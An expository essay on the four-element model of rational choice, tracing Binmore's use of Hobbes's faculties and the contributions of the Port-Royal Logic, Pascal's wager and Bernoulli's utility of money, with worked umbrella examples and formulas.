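# The four-element model of rational choice: feasible actions, preferences, beliefs and a choice principle, from Hobbes to artificial agents

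## What are the four elements, and how do they make a choice?

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose and how they ought to choose. An agent here is anything that can weigh alternatives and act on one of them. It is usually a person, though economists apply the same theory to families, firms and nations. The standard model of an agent has four parts: the actions it can take, its preferences over their possible outcomes, its beliefs about what it does not control, and a principle for choosing.

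Ken Binmore, a British mathematician who turned to economics and philosophy, matches the four elements with human faculties that the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes listed in the 1640s. In *Rational Decisions* (2008) and a handbook chapter, *Rationality* (2015), he turns Hobbes's strength of body into the feasible set, the actions that the agent can take in a given decision. The passions become preferences, experience becomes beliefs, and reason becomes the choice principle, the rule that picks an action given the other three. Reason in this sense does not set the agent's goals, a restriction that philosophers usually trace to David Hume. The modern model makes sense whether or not Hobbes meant anything like this, and it starts from a way of writing down a decision.

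### Actions, states and consequences

Binmore writes a decision problem as a function:

$$D: A \times B \to C$$

Here $A$ is the feasible set of actions, $B$ is the set of states of the world and $C$ is the set of consequences. A state of the world is one complete way that things outside the agent's control could be. The function $D$ returns the consequence $D(a, b)$ that results from taking action $a$ in state $b$.

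Suppose someone going out can either take an umbrella or leave it at home, and it will either rain or stay dry. Then $A$ has two members (take, leave), $B$ has two (rain, dry), and $D$ assigns a consequence to each of the four pairings, such as getting soaked for $D(\text{leave}, \text{rain})$.

To count as "complete", a state only has to leave "no relevant aspect undescribed", as the American statistician Leonard Savage put it (Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, the revised edition of the 1954 book that gave the theory much of its present vocabulary). What is relevant depends on the decision. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, points out that the choice about the umbrella depends on the probability of rain but not on the probability of a dust storm on Mars, so the storm can be left out of $B$.

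Most of Hobbes's list fits this notation. Strength of body determines $A$, beliefs concern $B$, and preferences rank the members of $C$. But the agent can choose only among actions, and the consequence of each action depends on a state that the agent may not know. The agent therefore needs reason, the remaining item on the list, to get from a ranking of consequences to a choice of action.

The model allows the agent to be unsure of the state but assumes that it knows $D$. This looks like a strong assumption, since an agent may not know what an action would lead to. Savage handles such ignorance by dividing the states more finely. In his example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. If the cook is also unsure whether one rotten egg would spoil the whole omelet, Savage counts four states instead of two, pairing each condition of the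 egg with each answer to that question. In the same way, someone who suspects that the umbrella leaks should split "rain" into rain with a sound umbrella and rain with a leaky one. Ignorance about $D$ then becomes uncertainty about which state in $B$ holds, which the agent's beliefs cover. Savage thought it obvious that this method always works, though he allowed that a thorough analysis might not be trivial.

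Savage treated later decisions similarly. If the omelet fails, the cook will have to choose another breakfast, and Savage includes that second choice in the first by listing "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast" as a single action. An action in the model can therefore be a whole plan.

An action is something the agent can do, such as picking up the umbrella. An act, in Savage's technical sense, is a function that assigns a consequence to every state, though many writers use the two terms interchangeably. Each action determines an act. If we hold "take" fixed in $D$ and let the state vary, we get the act that assigns "a walk under an umbrella" to rain and "a needless burden" to dry weather. *Mixed Extensions of Decision Problems under Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2013) explains how actions and acts differ, and credits this way of setting out a decision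 to Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's work of 1957.

Two actions can determine the same act. If an agent can take a black umbrella or a navy one and cares about nothing that differs between them, taking either leads to the same consequence in every state, so Savage would see no point in listing the two actions separately. Battigalli and colleagues note that merging them is harmless if the agent is indifferent between actions with identical consequences, an assumption they call consequentialism. An agent who cares about the action for its own sake, perhaps out of attachment to the black umbrella, violates this assumption unless the description of the consequence includes carrying that umbrella.

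There are also acts that no action determines. With four consequences and two states, there are $4^2 = 16$ functions from states to consequences, but only two of them are available in the umbrella problem. One of the other fourteen gives a soaking if the day is dry and an unencumbered dry walk if it rains, which nobody can bring about. With ten states and ten consequences, there are ten billion acts. Savage's theory requires the agent to have preferences over all of them, feasible or not, which is a good reason to reserve "feasible" for the short list in $A$.

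### The umbrella in numbers

So far the problem has a layout and nothing to settle it. A preference is a ranking of consequences, or of the actions that lead to them. The agent in this example likes best to walk unencumbered on a dry day. Next comes a dry day with a useless umbrella, then a rainy day with a useful one, and last a rainy day without one. A utility is a number that represents a preference, so that the preferred consequence gets the higher number. It does not by itself name a feeling or a cause of choice. A credence is a degree of belief, written as a probability. Let the agent's credence in rain be 0.3, and let its utilities be these:

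| | Rain (credence 0.3) | Dry (credence 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 8 |
| Leave it | 0 | 10 |

The usual choice principle is to maximise expected utility. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all states, of the credence in the state times the utility of the consequence:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{b \in B} p(b)\, u(D(a,b))$$

This comes to $0.3 \times 6 + 0.7 \times 8 = 7.4$ for taking the umbrella and $0.3 \times 0 + 0.7 \times 10 = 7.0$ for leaving it, so the agent takes the umbrella.

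Let $p$ be the agent's credence in rain. Taking the umbrella scores $8 - 2p$ and leaving it scores $10 - 10p$, so the two are equal when $p = 0.25$. The agent should take the umbrella if $p is above 0.25 and leave it if $p$ is below. The table gives the same threshold. Compared with leaving the umbrella, taking it scores 6 more if it rains and 2 less if it does not, so taking it is better when rain is more than a third as likely as dry weather.

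The choice depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between the utilities, not just their ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has an umbrella example with a credence of 0.6 in rain. If a dry walk without the umbrella scores 10, a dry walk with it 5 and a wet walk 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the scores are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella now wins by 4.4 to 4. Doubling every utility in the table above and then adding 3 changes the expected utilities from 7.4 and 7.0 to 17.8 and 17.0, so the agent still takes the umbrella. This changes only the zero and the unit of the scale, which are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, and it preserves the relative sizes of the gaps.

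Now change one element at a time and leave the others alone.

| What changes | Take | Leave | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 | 7.0 | take |
| No umbrella in the house | not feasible | 7.0 | leave |
| Forecast improves, credence in rain falls to 0.1 | 7.8 | 9.0 | leave |
| Agent dislikes carrying things, 1 off each utility for taking | 6.4 | 7.0 | leave |

With no umbrella in the house, the feasible set shrinks to a single action. The agent still expects rain just as much and would still rather have an umbrella, but neither affects what it does. The better forecast changes only the agent's beliefs. It raises the score of both actions, because both turn out better in dry weather, but it raises the score of leaving the umbrella by much more. When the agent dislikes carrying things, only its preferences are different. Any penalty above 0.4 would have changed the choice, and the full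 penalty of 1 raises the credence in rain at which the agent is indifferent from 0.25 to 0.375.

The choice principle can change too. A very cautious agent might compare only the worst outcome of each action and choose the action whose worst outcome is better. It takes the umbrella whenever it thinks rain is possible, whatever its exact credence, because 6 is better than 0. After the improved forecast, this agent would still take the umbrella and the expected-utility maximiser would leave it, even though they have the same beliefs, preferences and feasible actions.

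In the table, three different changes produce the same choice, so a neighbour who sees the agent go out without an umbrella cannot tell whether it owns one, expects rain or hates carrying things. An observer who wants to explain a choice by a single element has to hold the others fixed or know them from another source. It must also be legitimate to vary the elements separately, as the table does. Binmore makes this a requirement of rationality, which he calls Aesop's principle.

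### Advice and prediction

People use the model in two ways. The normative use concerns how an agent should choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the result as a minimal account of rationality, one that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. By this standard, an agent who is nearly certain of rain in the Sahara and takes an umbrella there makes no mistake. An agent does make a mistake if its choice doesn't fit its beliefs and preferences, as when it leaves the umbrella behind despite having the credence and utilities in the first table. It also makes a mistake if its preferences don't fit together, as when it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Savage wanted his principles mainly to check his own decisions for consistency. If someone who understood them perfectly well replied that they offended his taste, Savage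 did not see how to refute him. He could only report that circular preferences made him uncomfortable in much the way that contradictory beliefs did.

The descriptive use takes the same formulas as an account of how agents actually choose, and economists rely on it heavily. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* says that the normative model plays a part in factual economics once economists add the hypothesis that people are largely rational. Some economists claim only that the model predicts choices correctly, whatever the chooser's mental process. On either view the model can fail, though only a pattern of choices can show it, because for any single action there are preferences that would make it the best. Osborne (2002), in *An introduction to game theory*, imagines a diner who always orders the same dish when the bistro has no specials, but orders a different dish from the regular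 menu on a day with a special. No fixed ranking of the dishes fits that behaviour. Real people do similar things, since adding an undesirable option to a list sometimes changes what they pick from the rest. Savage himself called the theory, read as psychology, "crude and shallow", but insisted that everyone uses parts of it to predict what other people will do. Osborne thinks such failures may be unimportant for a study of how prices respond to the number of firms in an industry, but crucial for a study of advertising, which aims to alter preferences. Binmore defends the orthodox model against behavioural critics who say that it assumes too much. Their experiments do not count against the normative use in any case, since people's failure to follow a standard is not evidence that the standard is wrong.

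### Preferences need not be selfish

An agent in this model can care about others and still maximise its utility, just as a selfish agent does. Savage's list of what a consequence might involve includes money, health and the approval of friends, but also the well-being of others and the will of God. Osborne's version of the theory puts no restriction on the content of preferences, and one of his exercises describes a woman who values one unit of her own income as much as two units of another person's. If she can choose between 1 for herself and 4 for the other person, 2 and 1, or 3 and 0, she is indifferent between the first and last options, which are each worth 3 to her, and ranks the middle one lower, at 2.5.

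The umbrella example can show the same thing. Suppose the house has only one umbrella, and the agent's daughter will be going out later. If the agent cares whether she gets wet, taking the umbrella on a rainy day is worth less, say 3 instead of 6. Taking it now scores 6.5 and leaving it scores 7.0, so a parent who leaves it behind when it might rain is maximising expected utility. The parent's kindness enters only through the preferences, and the choice principle is the same one a thoroughly selfish agent would use.

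The model assumes that all of an agent's motives fit into one ranking. The economist Amartya Sen objected to this in 1977. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises him, describing a person's psychology requires three rankings: one for narrow self-interest, one for self-interest widened by sympathy (distress at others' suffering), and one for commitments, which can require a person to act against even this wider self-interest. A defender of the model can reply that whichever ranking governs the choice is the agent's preference, and that the model needs no other. The reply works for calculating what the parent at the door will do. It is weaker as an explanation, because the model assigns the same four numbers to a parent who leaves the umbrella from sympathy and one who leaves it because of a promise.

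## What did Hobbes mean by strength, experience, reason and passion?

Hobbes listed the four faculties in two works, both times before arguing about government. *The Elements of Law Natural and Politic* (1640) uses the list to sum up thirteen chapters on human nature: "strength of body, experience, reason, and passion". *De Cive*, which appeared in Latin in 1642 and in English in 1651, gives the same list at the very start: "Bodily strength, Experience, Reason, Passion".

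Hobbes asks how people with these faculties are inclined towards one another, and whether any of the faculties makes them fit for society from birth. He answers that none does. He grants that infants need other people to live, and that adults need them to live well. But he thinks a civil society is more than a gathering, because it rests on covenants. Children and fools do not understand the force of a covenant, and people who have never suffered from the lack of one do not see its benefit. In his view, people become fit for society through education. Their natural inclination is to seek company for honour or profit, and he traces all great and lasting societies to mutual fear.

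So Hobbes's list began as an inventory of human nature for use in politics. Binmore instead uses each item in a theory of how a single agent chooses an action. Whether the items fit that theory depends on what Hobbes meant by each word. He defines them most fully in *Leviathan* (1651).

### Experience

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes defines experience as "much memory, or memory of many things". *The Elements* gives a more exact definition, in which experience is having had many experiments. An experiment is the memory of one thing following another, whether someone arranged it, by putting an object into a fire to see what happens, or merely noticed it, as when a fair morning follows a red evening. Someone who has often seen rain follow clouds comes to treat clouds as a sign of rain, and Hobbes calls careful conjecture from such signs prudence. He thinks old people are more prudent than young ones,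 other things being equal, because they remember more.

These conjectures come in degrees. If a sign has proved right twenty times for every time it failed, Hobbes says, a man may bet on the event at twenty to one but "may not conclude it for a truth". In modern terms, his credence is 20/21, or about 0.95. With that credence in rain and the utilities from the umbrella example, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 6.1 and leaving it has 0.5. Binmore's match between experience and beliefs is close here, because experience supplies graded beliefs about things outside the agent's control. Hobbes even ties the strength of a belief to a bet, as decision theorists did much later.

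The fit is imperfect because the model leaves out where beliefs come from, which matters to Hobbes. A man who had seen rain follow twenty dark mornings, and still felt sure that the next would bring a dry day, would be imprudent by Hobbes's standard. Prudence also covers both the state of the world, as when clouds suggest rain, and what an action will lead to, while the model separates the two. Hobbes writes in *Leviathan* that anyone wondering what will become of a criminal recalls what followed similar crimes and thinks in order of the crime, the officer, the prison, the judge and the gallows. Binmore's notation represents what actions lead to by the function $D$, which the agent is assumed to know already.

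### Passion and deliberation

Hobbes explains the passions in terms of motion. Before anyone walks, speaks or strikes, small movements begin inside the body, which Hobbes calls endeavour. Endeavour towards something is appetite or desire, and endeavour away from it is aversion. People call the objects of their appetites good and the objects of their aversions evil, and Hobbes denies that the objects themselves supply any common rule of good and evil. This account is close to the modern notion of preference. The passions he lists include benevolence, the desire of good to another, as well as covetousness and ambition.

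A preference compares two things, whereas an appetite can be for one thing alone. Many of Hobbes's passions also contain a belief. Hope is appetite with the opinion that one will get what one wants. Without that opinion, the same appetite is despair. Fear is aversion with the opinion that the object will do harm. To fit these passions into the model, we have to split each into a preference and a belief, which go into different parts of the calculation. Someone who hopes for a dry walk prefers dry weather and has some credence that the day will be dry.

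In Hobbes's account, the faculties also influence each other. People acquire most of their appetites for particular things from experience of those things' effects. Desires in turn direct thinking, and Hobbes compares thoughts to scouts and spies that the desires send out to find the way to what they want. Binmore, by contrast, requires a rational agent to keep its preferences and beliefs independent. Hobbes also says that the body changes continually, so the same things cannot always cause the same appetites in the same person. The model can still represent what someone wants at the moment of choice, and for that purpose preference matches passion well, but it does not capture the changes that Hobbes describes.

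Choice comes at the end of a sequence of passions. As the good and bad consequences of an action come to mind in turn, a person feels an appetite for it, then an aversion, then perhaps the appetite again. Hobbes calls this sequence deliberation. It lasts until the person acts or comes to think the action impossible. The will is the last appetite or aversion before the person acts or refrains from acting. Animals go through the same sequence, so Hobbes concludes that they also deliberate and have wills.

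One of his examples shows how well this can fit the model. A man on a ship in a storm throws his goods into the sea to save his life. Hobbes calls the action wholly voluntary and says that only the hardness of the choice, which the winds caused, is involuntary. A decision theorist would similarly say that the man may value his goods exactly as he did before the storm, but he can no longer keep both the goods and his life, and he ranks his life higher.

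### Strength and power

Bodily strength seems a narrow stand-in for everything an agent can do. Hobbes has a broader concept, power, which he defines in *Leviathan* as a person's "present means to obtain some future apparent good". Natural power is outstanding ability of body or mind, such as strength, good looks, prudence and eloquence. Instrumental power is a means of getting more power, such as riches, reputation, friends and good luck. Since a rich person with many friends can do things that a strong person without either cannot, power is closer to the feasible set than strength is. It still differs from the feasible set because it is a stock of means rather than a list of actions. Because prudence, which comes from experience, is one of the powers, experience helps determine what an agent can do as well as what it believes.

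In *De Cive*, Hobbes uses strength to argue that people are equal. He writes that the human body is so fragile that even the weakest man can easily kill the strongest, and that people who can do the greatest thing to each other, which is to kill, are equals. No one therefore has good reason to rely on his own strength for safety. The argument involves options, because it compares people by what they are able to do, but its conclusion is about how they stand in relation to one another. That conclusion requires people to be close enough in strength, whereas Binmore needs strength only to determine which actions are open to a particular agent, so it can differ between agents by any amount.

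Hobbes comes closest to describing a feasible set in his account of deliberation. In *The Elements* he says that a person can deliberate only about a future action, and only where there is hope of doing it or a possibility of not doing it. Nobody deliberates about what must happen anyway. In *Leviathan* he adds that people do not deliberate about things they know or think to be impossible, but may well deliberate about impossible things that they think possible, "not knowing it is in vain".

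This makes the agent's opinion decisive. Suppose someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella, not realising that a neighbour borrowed it that morning. By Hobbes's account this is real deliberation, but in the model taking the umbrella does not belong to $A$, because the agent cannot take it. Hobbes's account is the better description of the person's thinking, though Binmore's definition better describes what can result from it.

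### Reason

Binmore interprets reason as the rule for choosing an action. Hobbes defines it in *Leviathan* as "nothing but reckoning", meaning adding and subtracting the consequences of general names. Adding two names makes an affirmation, adding two affirmations makes a syllogism, and adding many syllogisms makes a demonstration. He compares someone who takes conclusions on trust to a householder who accepts the totals in the accounts without checking the bills.

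Hobbes thinks this sort of reasoning takes words and training. Children have no reason until they can speak, and animals never have it. Most adults can reason a little, as in counting, but make little use of it in everyday life, where they rely on memory, prudence, inclination and a good deal of luck. Reason in this sense cannot be the model's choice principle, because every agent that chooses must have a choice principle, and Hobbes holds that animals deliberate and will without reason.

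Reason provides knowledge of consequences. It produces science, which shows how one fact depends on another, so that people who control the causes can bring about the effects. Hobbes says that the person who deliberates best is the one who has, "by experience, or reason", the surest prospect of what will follow, so he treats both as sources of foresight. If reason has a place in Binmore's notation, it is in working out $D$ at least as much as in choosing from $A$.

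Reason has a further task in Hobbes, and his texts support two readings of it. He writes in *The Elements* that reason is the same in everyone because everyone wants guidance towards their own good, and that giving this guidance is the work of reason. This matches Binmore's conception, in which reason serves ends that it does not set. But Hobbes then says that there is no law of nature other than reason, and that its precepts show the ways of peace where people can have peace, and of defence where they cannot. One such precept is that each person should give up the right to all things. *De Cive* likewise says that right reason directs people to seek peace while there is hope of it and to look for help in war when there is none. The principle of maximising expected utility contains no such advice, and it applies equally well to someone who prefers a glorious death to a quiet life.

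The two can be reconciled if the laws of nature are results that Hobbes reached by applying the choice principle to one near-universal preference. Hobbes holds that everyone shuns death above all other natural evils, by an impulse as strong as the one that makes a stone fall. Given this preference and the belief that a war among equals never ends in a secure victory, a rule for choosing the best means will recommend peace. The conditional form of his precept supports this reading, because its advice changes with the hope of peace, as it should if it depends on beliefs.

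However, a law of this sort binds only people who have the preference. Eggers (2011), in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, reports that a minority of scholars find unconditional duties in Hobbes's theory, though he thinks their view faces serious problems. If they are right, reason in Hobbes can rule out an action whatever the agent wants, which Binmore's version omits. Hume, by contrast, later held that reason doesn't determine any of our ends, including survival.

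### Is the last appetite a choice principle?

Hobbes defines the will as the appetite that comes immediately before the action, so it cannot be the rule that does the choosing, even when deliberation ends in an action without any help from reason. Suppose the agent at the door wants free hands, then thinks of getting soaked, then thinks again of carrying a useless umbrella all day, and leaves without it. In Hobbes's terms, the agent's will was to leave the umbrella. If the thought of rain had returned before the door closed, the will might have been to take it. In both cases the agent acts on its last appetite, which is true by definition.

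For that reason, "act on your last appetite" is no use as a choice principle. Nobody can fail to follow it, unlike the rule to maximise expected utility. It also doesn't distinguish an agent who maximises expected utility from a cautious one who looks only at the worst outcome, since both have a last appetite before they act. Hobbes seems to have intended this. Scholastic philosophers had defined the will as a rational appetite, and Hobbes objects that this would rule out voluntary acts against reason, which he evidently thinks are common.

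In some passages, though, Hobbes comes closer to a rule. He writes that a chain of consequences is an apparent good if, as far as a person can see ahead, the good in it is greater than the evil. In a later chapter of *Leviathan* he criticises irresolution on similar grounds. When someone has weighed a matter for as long as time permits and still cannot decide, the difference must be small, and to go on hesitating is to overvalue little things. By this reasoning, the agent with scores of 7.4 and 7.0 should presumably take the umbrella without further delay. In *The Elements* Hobbes adds that rewards and punishments move the will only to the extent that people believe they will arrive.

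Together, these remarks amount to a sketch of something like expected utility, in which a person looks ahead, weighs the good against the evil, and gives less weight to what they doubt. Hobbes gives no way, however, to compare a larger, less likely gain with a smaller, more likely loss. He also never states, in his account of deliberation, that the last appetite must be for the greater apparent good. He explains how a choice comes about but does not supply a rule of choice, though his account leaves room for one.

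### Hobbes and game theory

Since a 1969 study by the philosopher David Gauthier, many scholars have applied game theory to Hobbes's state of nature, which is life without government. Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. Most of these scholars have asked whether the state of nature is a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two people does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but if both attack, both end up worse off than if neither had. According to Eggers, Jean Hampton accepts this description for at least one of the accounts of conflict in *Leviathan*. Gauthier's own later work seems to favour an assurance game, in which each person would rather keep the peace provided that the other does.

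Eggers argues that no single game will do, because Hobbes describes two sorts of people. Moderates want to survive and be left alone. Others, whom the philosopher Gregory Kavka named dominators, enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Eggers ranks the four possible outcomes for each, with 1 as the best:

| Outcome for the person choosing | Dominator | Moderate |
|---|---|---|
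| Attacks a peaceful opponent | 1 | 2 |
| Neither attacks | 2 | 1 |
| Both attack | 3 | 3 |
| Stays peaceful and is attacked | 4 | 4 |

Two dominators are in a prisoner's dilemma, and two moderates are in an assurance game. When a moderate meets a dominator, the dominator will attack whatever the moderate does, so the moderate should attack too. In a harsher situation, two people need the same thing to stay alive and cannot share it. Giving it up means certain death, so they fight, and only one survives. Eggers thinks that previous writers overlooked these contests, and that the fear they create makes it reasonable to strike first in other encounters.

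The hard case is two moderates, who would both be happiest with peace. In Eggers's account they attack anyway, because they dread death above everything and cannot tell whom they are facing, so they choose the action whose worst outcome is less bad. The very cautious agent with the umbrella follows the same rule, and a moderate ranks the four outcomes in the same order as the umbrella table. Peace on both sides corresponds to a dry walk without the umbrella, and being attacked while peaceful corresponds to a soaking. If we borrow the utilities from that table (10, 8, 6 and 0), a moderate who maximises expected utility should attack only if the credence that the other will attack is above 0.25. A cautious moderate strikes first even when the credence is below that.

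So whether it is rational for moderates to attack depends on the choice principle, on how likely the outcomes are, and on how much better one outcome is than another. Eggers concedes that Hobbes does not specify the last two, and that without them nobody can establish that a moderate's attack is rational all things considered. Eggers says that anyone who fills in these gaps is producing a new Hobbesian theory and no longer interpreting the old one.

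One can use a later theory to check whether an argument works without claiming that its author held the theory, so critics who reject the whole approach as an anachronism seem too hasty. A more serious objection is that Hobbes did not think people were rational. Peter Berkowitz, whom Eggers quotes, says that Hobbes has "an irrational actor model" of politics. There is good evidence for this. In *De Cive* Hobbes attributes some men's will to hurt others to vainglory and a false estimate of their own strength. In *The Elements* he says that most people provoke others out of vanity, comparison or appetite, with no assurance that the odds favour them. In *Leviathan* he complains of people who demand that right reason decide a dispute when they mean their own passions. People consistently overestimate their power because they want to be powerful. The model can record the inflated belief as a credence,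 but it cannot explain this bias.

Eggers replies that game theory requires only instrumental rationality. A man driven by hatred can be as rational in this sense as anyone, if he acts consistently and pursues what his hatred makes him want. He falls short only if he misjudges his desires, his means or his situation. Eggers thinks that the argument in *Leviathan* that the state of nature leads to war does not depend on such mistakes, because it starts from people's realistic sense that they are equal in ability and from goods that two people cannot both have. He also denies that Hobbes believed, or needed to believe, that people are perfectly rational. Hobbes set out to show that no rational person could want to live outside civil society, and this can be sound advice even for readers who are often foolish.

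The reply is persuasive for *Leviathan*, but Eggers confines it to that book and accepts that irrationality does more to cause the war in *The Elements* and *De Cive*. The case for Hobbes as a theorist of rational choice is therefore weakest in the two books where he lists the four faculties.

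## What did writers from Pascal to Bentham add?

In the last chapter of a 1662 logic textbook, the French theologians Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole supplied the rule that Hobbes lacked for comparing a large but unlikely gain with a small but likely loss.

### The Port-Royal rule

The book was *Logic or the Art of Thinking*, usually called the Port-Royal Logic after the abbey both men had ties to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Port Royal Logic*, it was in many ways the most widely read text in formal logic between Aristotle and the end of the nineteenth century.

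Arnauld and Nicole say that we should consider a good or harm together with the probability that it will happen, and look "geometrically" at the proportion between them. They complain that people look only at the size of what they hope for or fear. One princess, after hearing that a falling ceiling had crushed some people, would not enter a house until someone had inspected it. Lottery players like the idea of winning twenty thousand crowns for one crown, and forget that each of them may be thirty thousand times more likely to lose than to win.

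They illustrate it with a game in which ten people each put in a crown and one of them takes the pot. Each player can win nine crowns or lose one, but losing is nine times as likely as winning, so the possible gain and loss balance. In modern notation, the average gain is $0.1 \times 9 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0$. The same calculation for the lottery gives an average loss of about a third of a crown per ticket.

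These pages may contain the first use of the word "probability" for something measurable, and Arnauld and Nicole apply it well beyond gambling. They argue that people who are terrified of dying in a thunderstorm are unreasonable, because lightning kills at most one person in two million. Fear, they say, should be proportional to both the magnitude of the harm and its probability. Hobbes had combined a desire and a belief in his definition of fear, whereas Arnauld and Nicole separate the two, treat each as a quantity and, in effect, multiply them.

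A small good can therefore outweigh any larger finite good if it is sufficiently more probable. But nothing finite can outweigh an infinite good. Arnauld and Nicole end the *Logic* by concluding that the slightest improvement in a person's chance of salvation is worth more than all the happiness of this world. According to an editor's note in the modern translation, Arnauld borrowed here from Blaise Pascal's wager.

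### Pascal's wager

Pascal, in *Pensées*, a collection of notes that his friends published in 1670, after his death, starts from the claim that reason cannot settle whether God exists. He compares the question to a coin toss at an infinite distance. An imagined reader replies that the sensible course is not to bet at all. Pascal answers that this is not an option, because "you are embarked": living one way or the other already amounts to a bet. In the terms of the model, the feasible set contains two actions, and there are two states:

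| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager that God exists | an eternity of happy life | nothing lost |
| Wager that he does not | that life forgone | nothing gained |

Pascal's opening argument needs no probabilities. He writes, "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing." Wagering for God is better in the left-hand column and no worse in the right-hand one, so decision theorists say that it dominates the alternative. An agent who sees this can choose without any opinion about which state holds.

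The reader then objects that he may be staking too much. A believer gives up some pleasures, so anyone who wagers on God and is wrong loses something, and the other bet now does better in the right-hand column. Pascal therefore needs probabilities, and he supposes that the chances are equal and that the stake is one life. With two lives to win, the average return is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, which equals the stake, and Pascal says that one might still play. With three lives to win, it is 1.5, and refusing would be imprudent. But the prize is an eternity of happy life, so the case for playing is overwhelming.

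The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley (2007), in *Rationality*, see in this passage the principle of insufficient reason, the idea that someone with no grounds for favouring either possibility should treat the two as equally likely. It is a doubtful principle, since having no evidence about a coin is different from knowing that the coin is fair. Pascal doesn't need it for long. He goes on to say that one should give up everything whenever the prize is infinite and the chances of losing are not infinitely greater than the chance of winning. If $p$ is the agent's credence that God exists and $f$ is the finite value of a devout life in a world without God, then

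$$EU(\text{wager for God}) = p \times \infty + (1-p) \times f = \infty$$

for every $p$ above zero, while wagering against God has only a finite expected utility. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, the philosopher Alan Hájek treats the arguments from dominance, from equal chances and from any positive chance as three separate arguments. Only the last is what people traditionally mean by Pascal's wager.

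Because the prize is infinite, wagering for God outright has no higher expected utility than tossing a coin and wagering only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity. A plan to wager only after winning the lottery also has infinite expected utility. Bartha, in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, counts this among the two most compelling recent objections to the wager. The other is that maximising expected utility is incompatible with infinite utilities. He thinks both objections disappear if we represent preferences by ratios between utilities instead of giving each outcome its own number.

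That repair leaves the columns unchanged, and they still allow for only one God, who rewards those who bet on him. If the agent also gives some credence to a god who rewards only honest doubters, betting on Pascal's God is no longer at least as good as doubting in every state, and both options have infinite expected utility.

At the end of the passage the reader accepts the argument but says he is so made that he cannot believe. Pascal tells him to act as believers do, taking holy water and having masses said, because this will bring belief in time. The reader's feasible set includes going to mass but not believing at will. He would be choosing an action to change his own beliefs because of what he stands to gain by holding the new ones. Binmore's demand that a rational agent keep its beliefs independent of its preferences would rule this out.

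### Bernoulli on the value of money

In the Port-Royal examples, a crown has the same value whoever wins it. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli rejects this in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954), the English translation of a Latin paper from 1738. He imagines a very poor man who comes by a lottery ticket that will pay either nothing or 20,000 ducats, with equal probability. On average the ticket pays 10,000. Bernoulli thinks the poor man would still do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. Since both would be right to make this trade, they cannot be using the same rule to value the ticket. Bernoulli says that the price of a thing is the same for everyone, but its utility depends on the circumstances of the person valuing it.

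The problem that prompted the paper came from his cousin Nicolas Bernoulli. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this happens on the first toss he pays Paul one ducat, if on the second two ducats, if on the third four, and so on, doubling each time. The probability that heads first appears on toss $n$ is $1/2^n$, and the payment is then $2^{n-1}$ ducats, so Paul's average winnings are

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{2^n} \times 2^{n-1} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} + \dots = \infty$$

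Under the accepted rule, Paul should refuse to sell his place in the game at any finite price, but Nicolas observed that any fairly reasonable man would gladly sell it for twenty ducats. This problem is called the St Petersburg game or St Petersburg paradox.

Bernoulli solves it with an assumption about how utility depends on wealth. For a very small gain, he says, the increase in utility is proportional to the gain and inversely proportional to what the person already has. If $x$ is the person's wealth and $b$ is a constant, then

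$$dy = \frac{b\,dx}{x}, \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad y = b \log \frac{x}{a}$$

where $y$ is the utility of moving from an initial wealth of $a$ to a wealth of $x$. On this scale every doubling adds the same amount of utility, so going from 100 ducats to 200 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. In support, Bernoulli compares a man who has a fortune of 100,000 ducats with one who has 100,000 half-ducats. A ducat means to the richer man exactly what a half-ducat means to the other, so a gain of one ducat brings the poorer man twice the utility. Bernoulli admits exceptions. A rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom may value that gain more than a poorer man would.

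The value of a gamble is then the sure gain that has the same average utility. Because averaging logarithms amounts to multiplying the numbers themselves, raised to the power of their probabilities, the value $V$ of a gamble that pays $x_1, x_2, \dots$ with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ satisfies

$$a + V = (a + x_1)^{p_1} \times (a + x_2)^{p_2} \times \dots$$

In the St Petersburg game, the logarithm of the prize grows by a constant amount with each toss while its probability halves, so the probability-weighted sum of the logarithms is finite. If Paul has nothing, the game is worth exactly two ducats to him. If he has ten ducats it is worth about three, with a hundred about four, and with a thousand about six. He should pay twenty only if he has an enormous fortune.

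Bernoulli also applies the rule to trade. Sempronius has 4,000 ducats' worth of goods at home and 8,000 abroad, which he must bring back by sea, and one ship in ten sinks. If he loads everything on one ship, he has a 0.9 chance of ending up with 12,000 ducats and a 0.1 chance of being left with 4,000. The shipment is worth

$$12{,}000^{0.9} \times 4{,}000^{0.1} - 4{,}000 \approx 6{,}751$$

ducats to him. If he divides it equally between two ships, both arrive with probability 0.81, one arrives with probability 0.18, and both sink with probability 0.01:

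$$12{,}000^{0.81} \times 8{,}000^{0.18} \times 4{,}000^{0.01} - 4{,}000 \approx 7{,}033$$

An average of 7,200 ducats' worth of goods arrives either way, so by the old rule Sempronius has no reason to split the cargo. By Bernoulli's rule he gains about 282 ducats by splitting it between two ships. He gains more by using more ships, though the cargo's value to him never rises above 7,200 ducats. The calculation assumes that the ships sink independently. If they sail together and one storm would sink both, he gains nothing by splitting the cargo.

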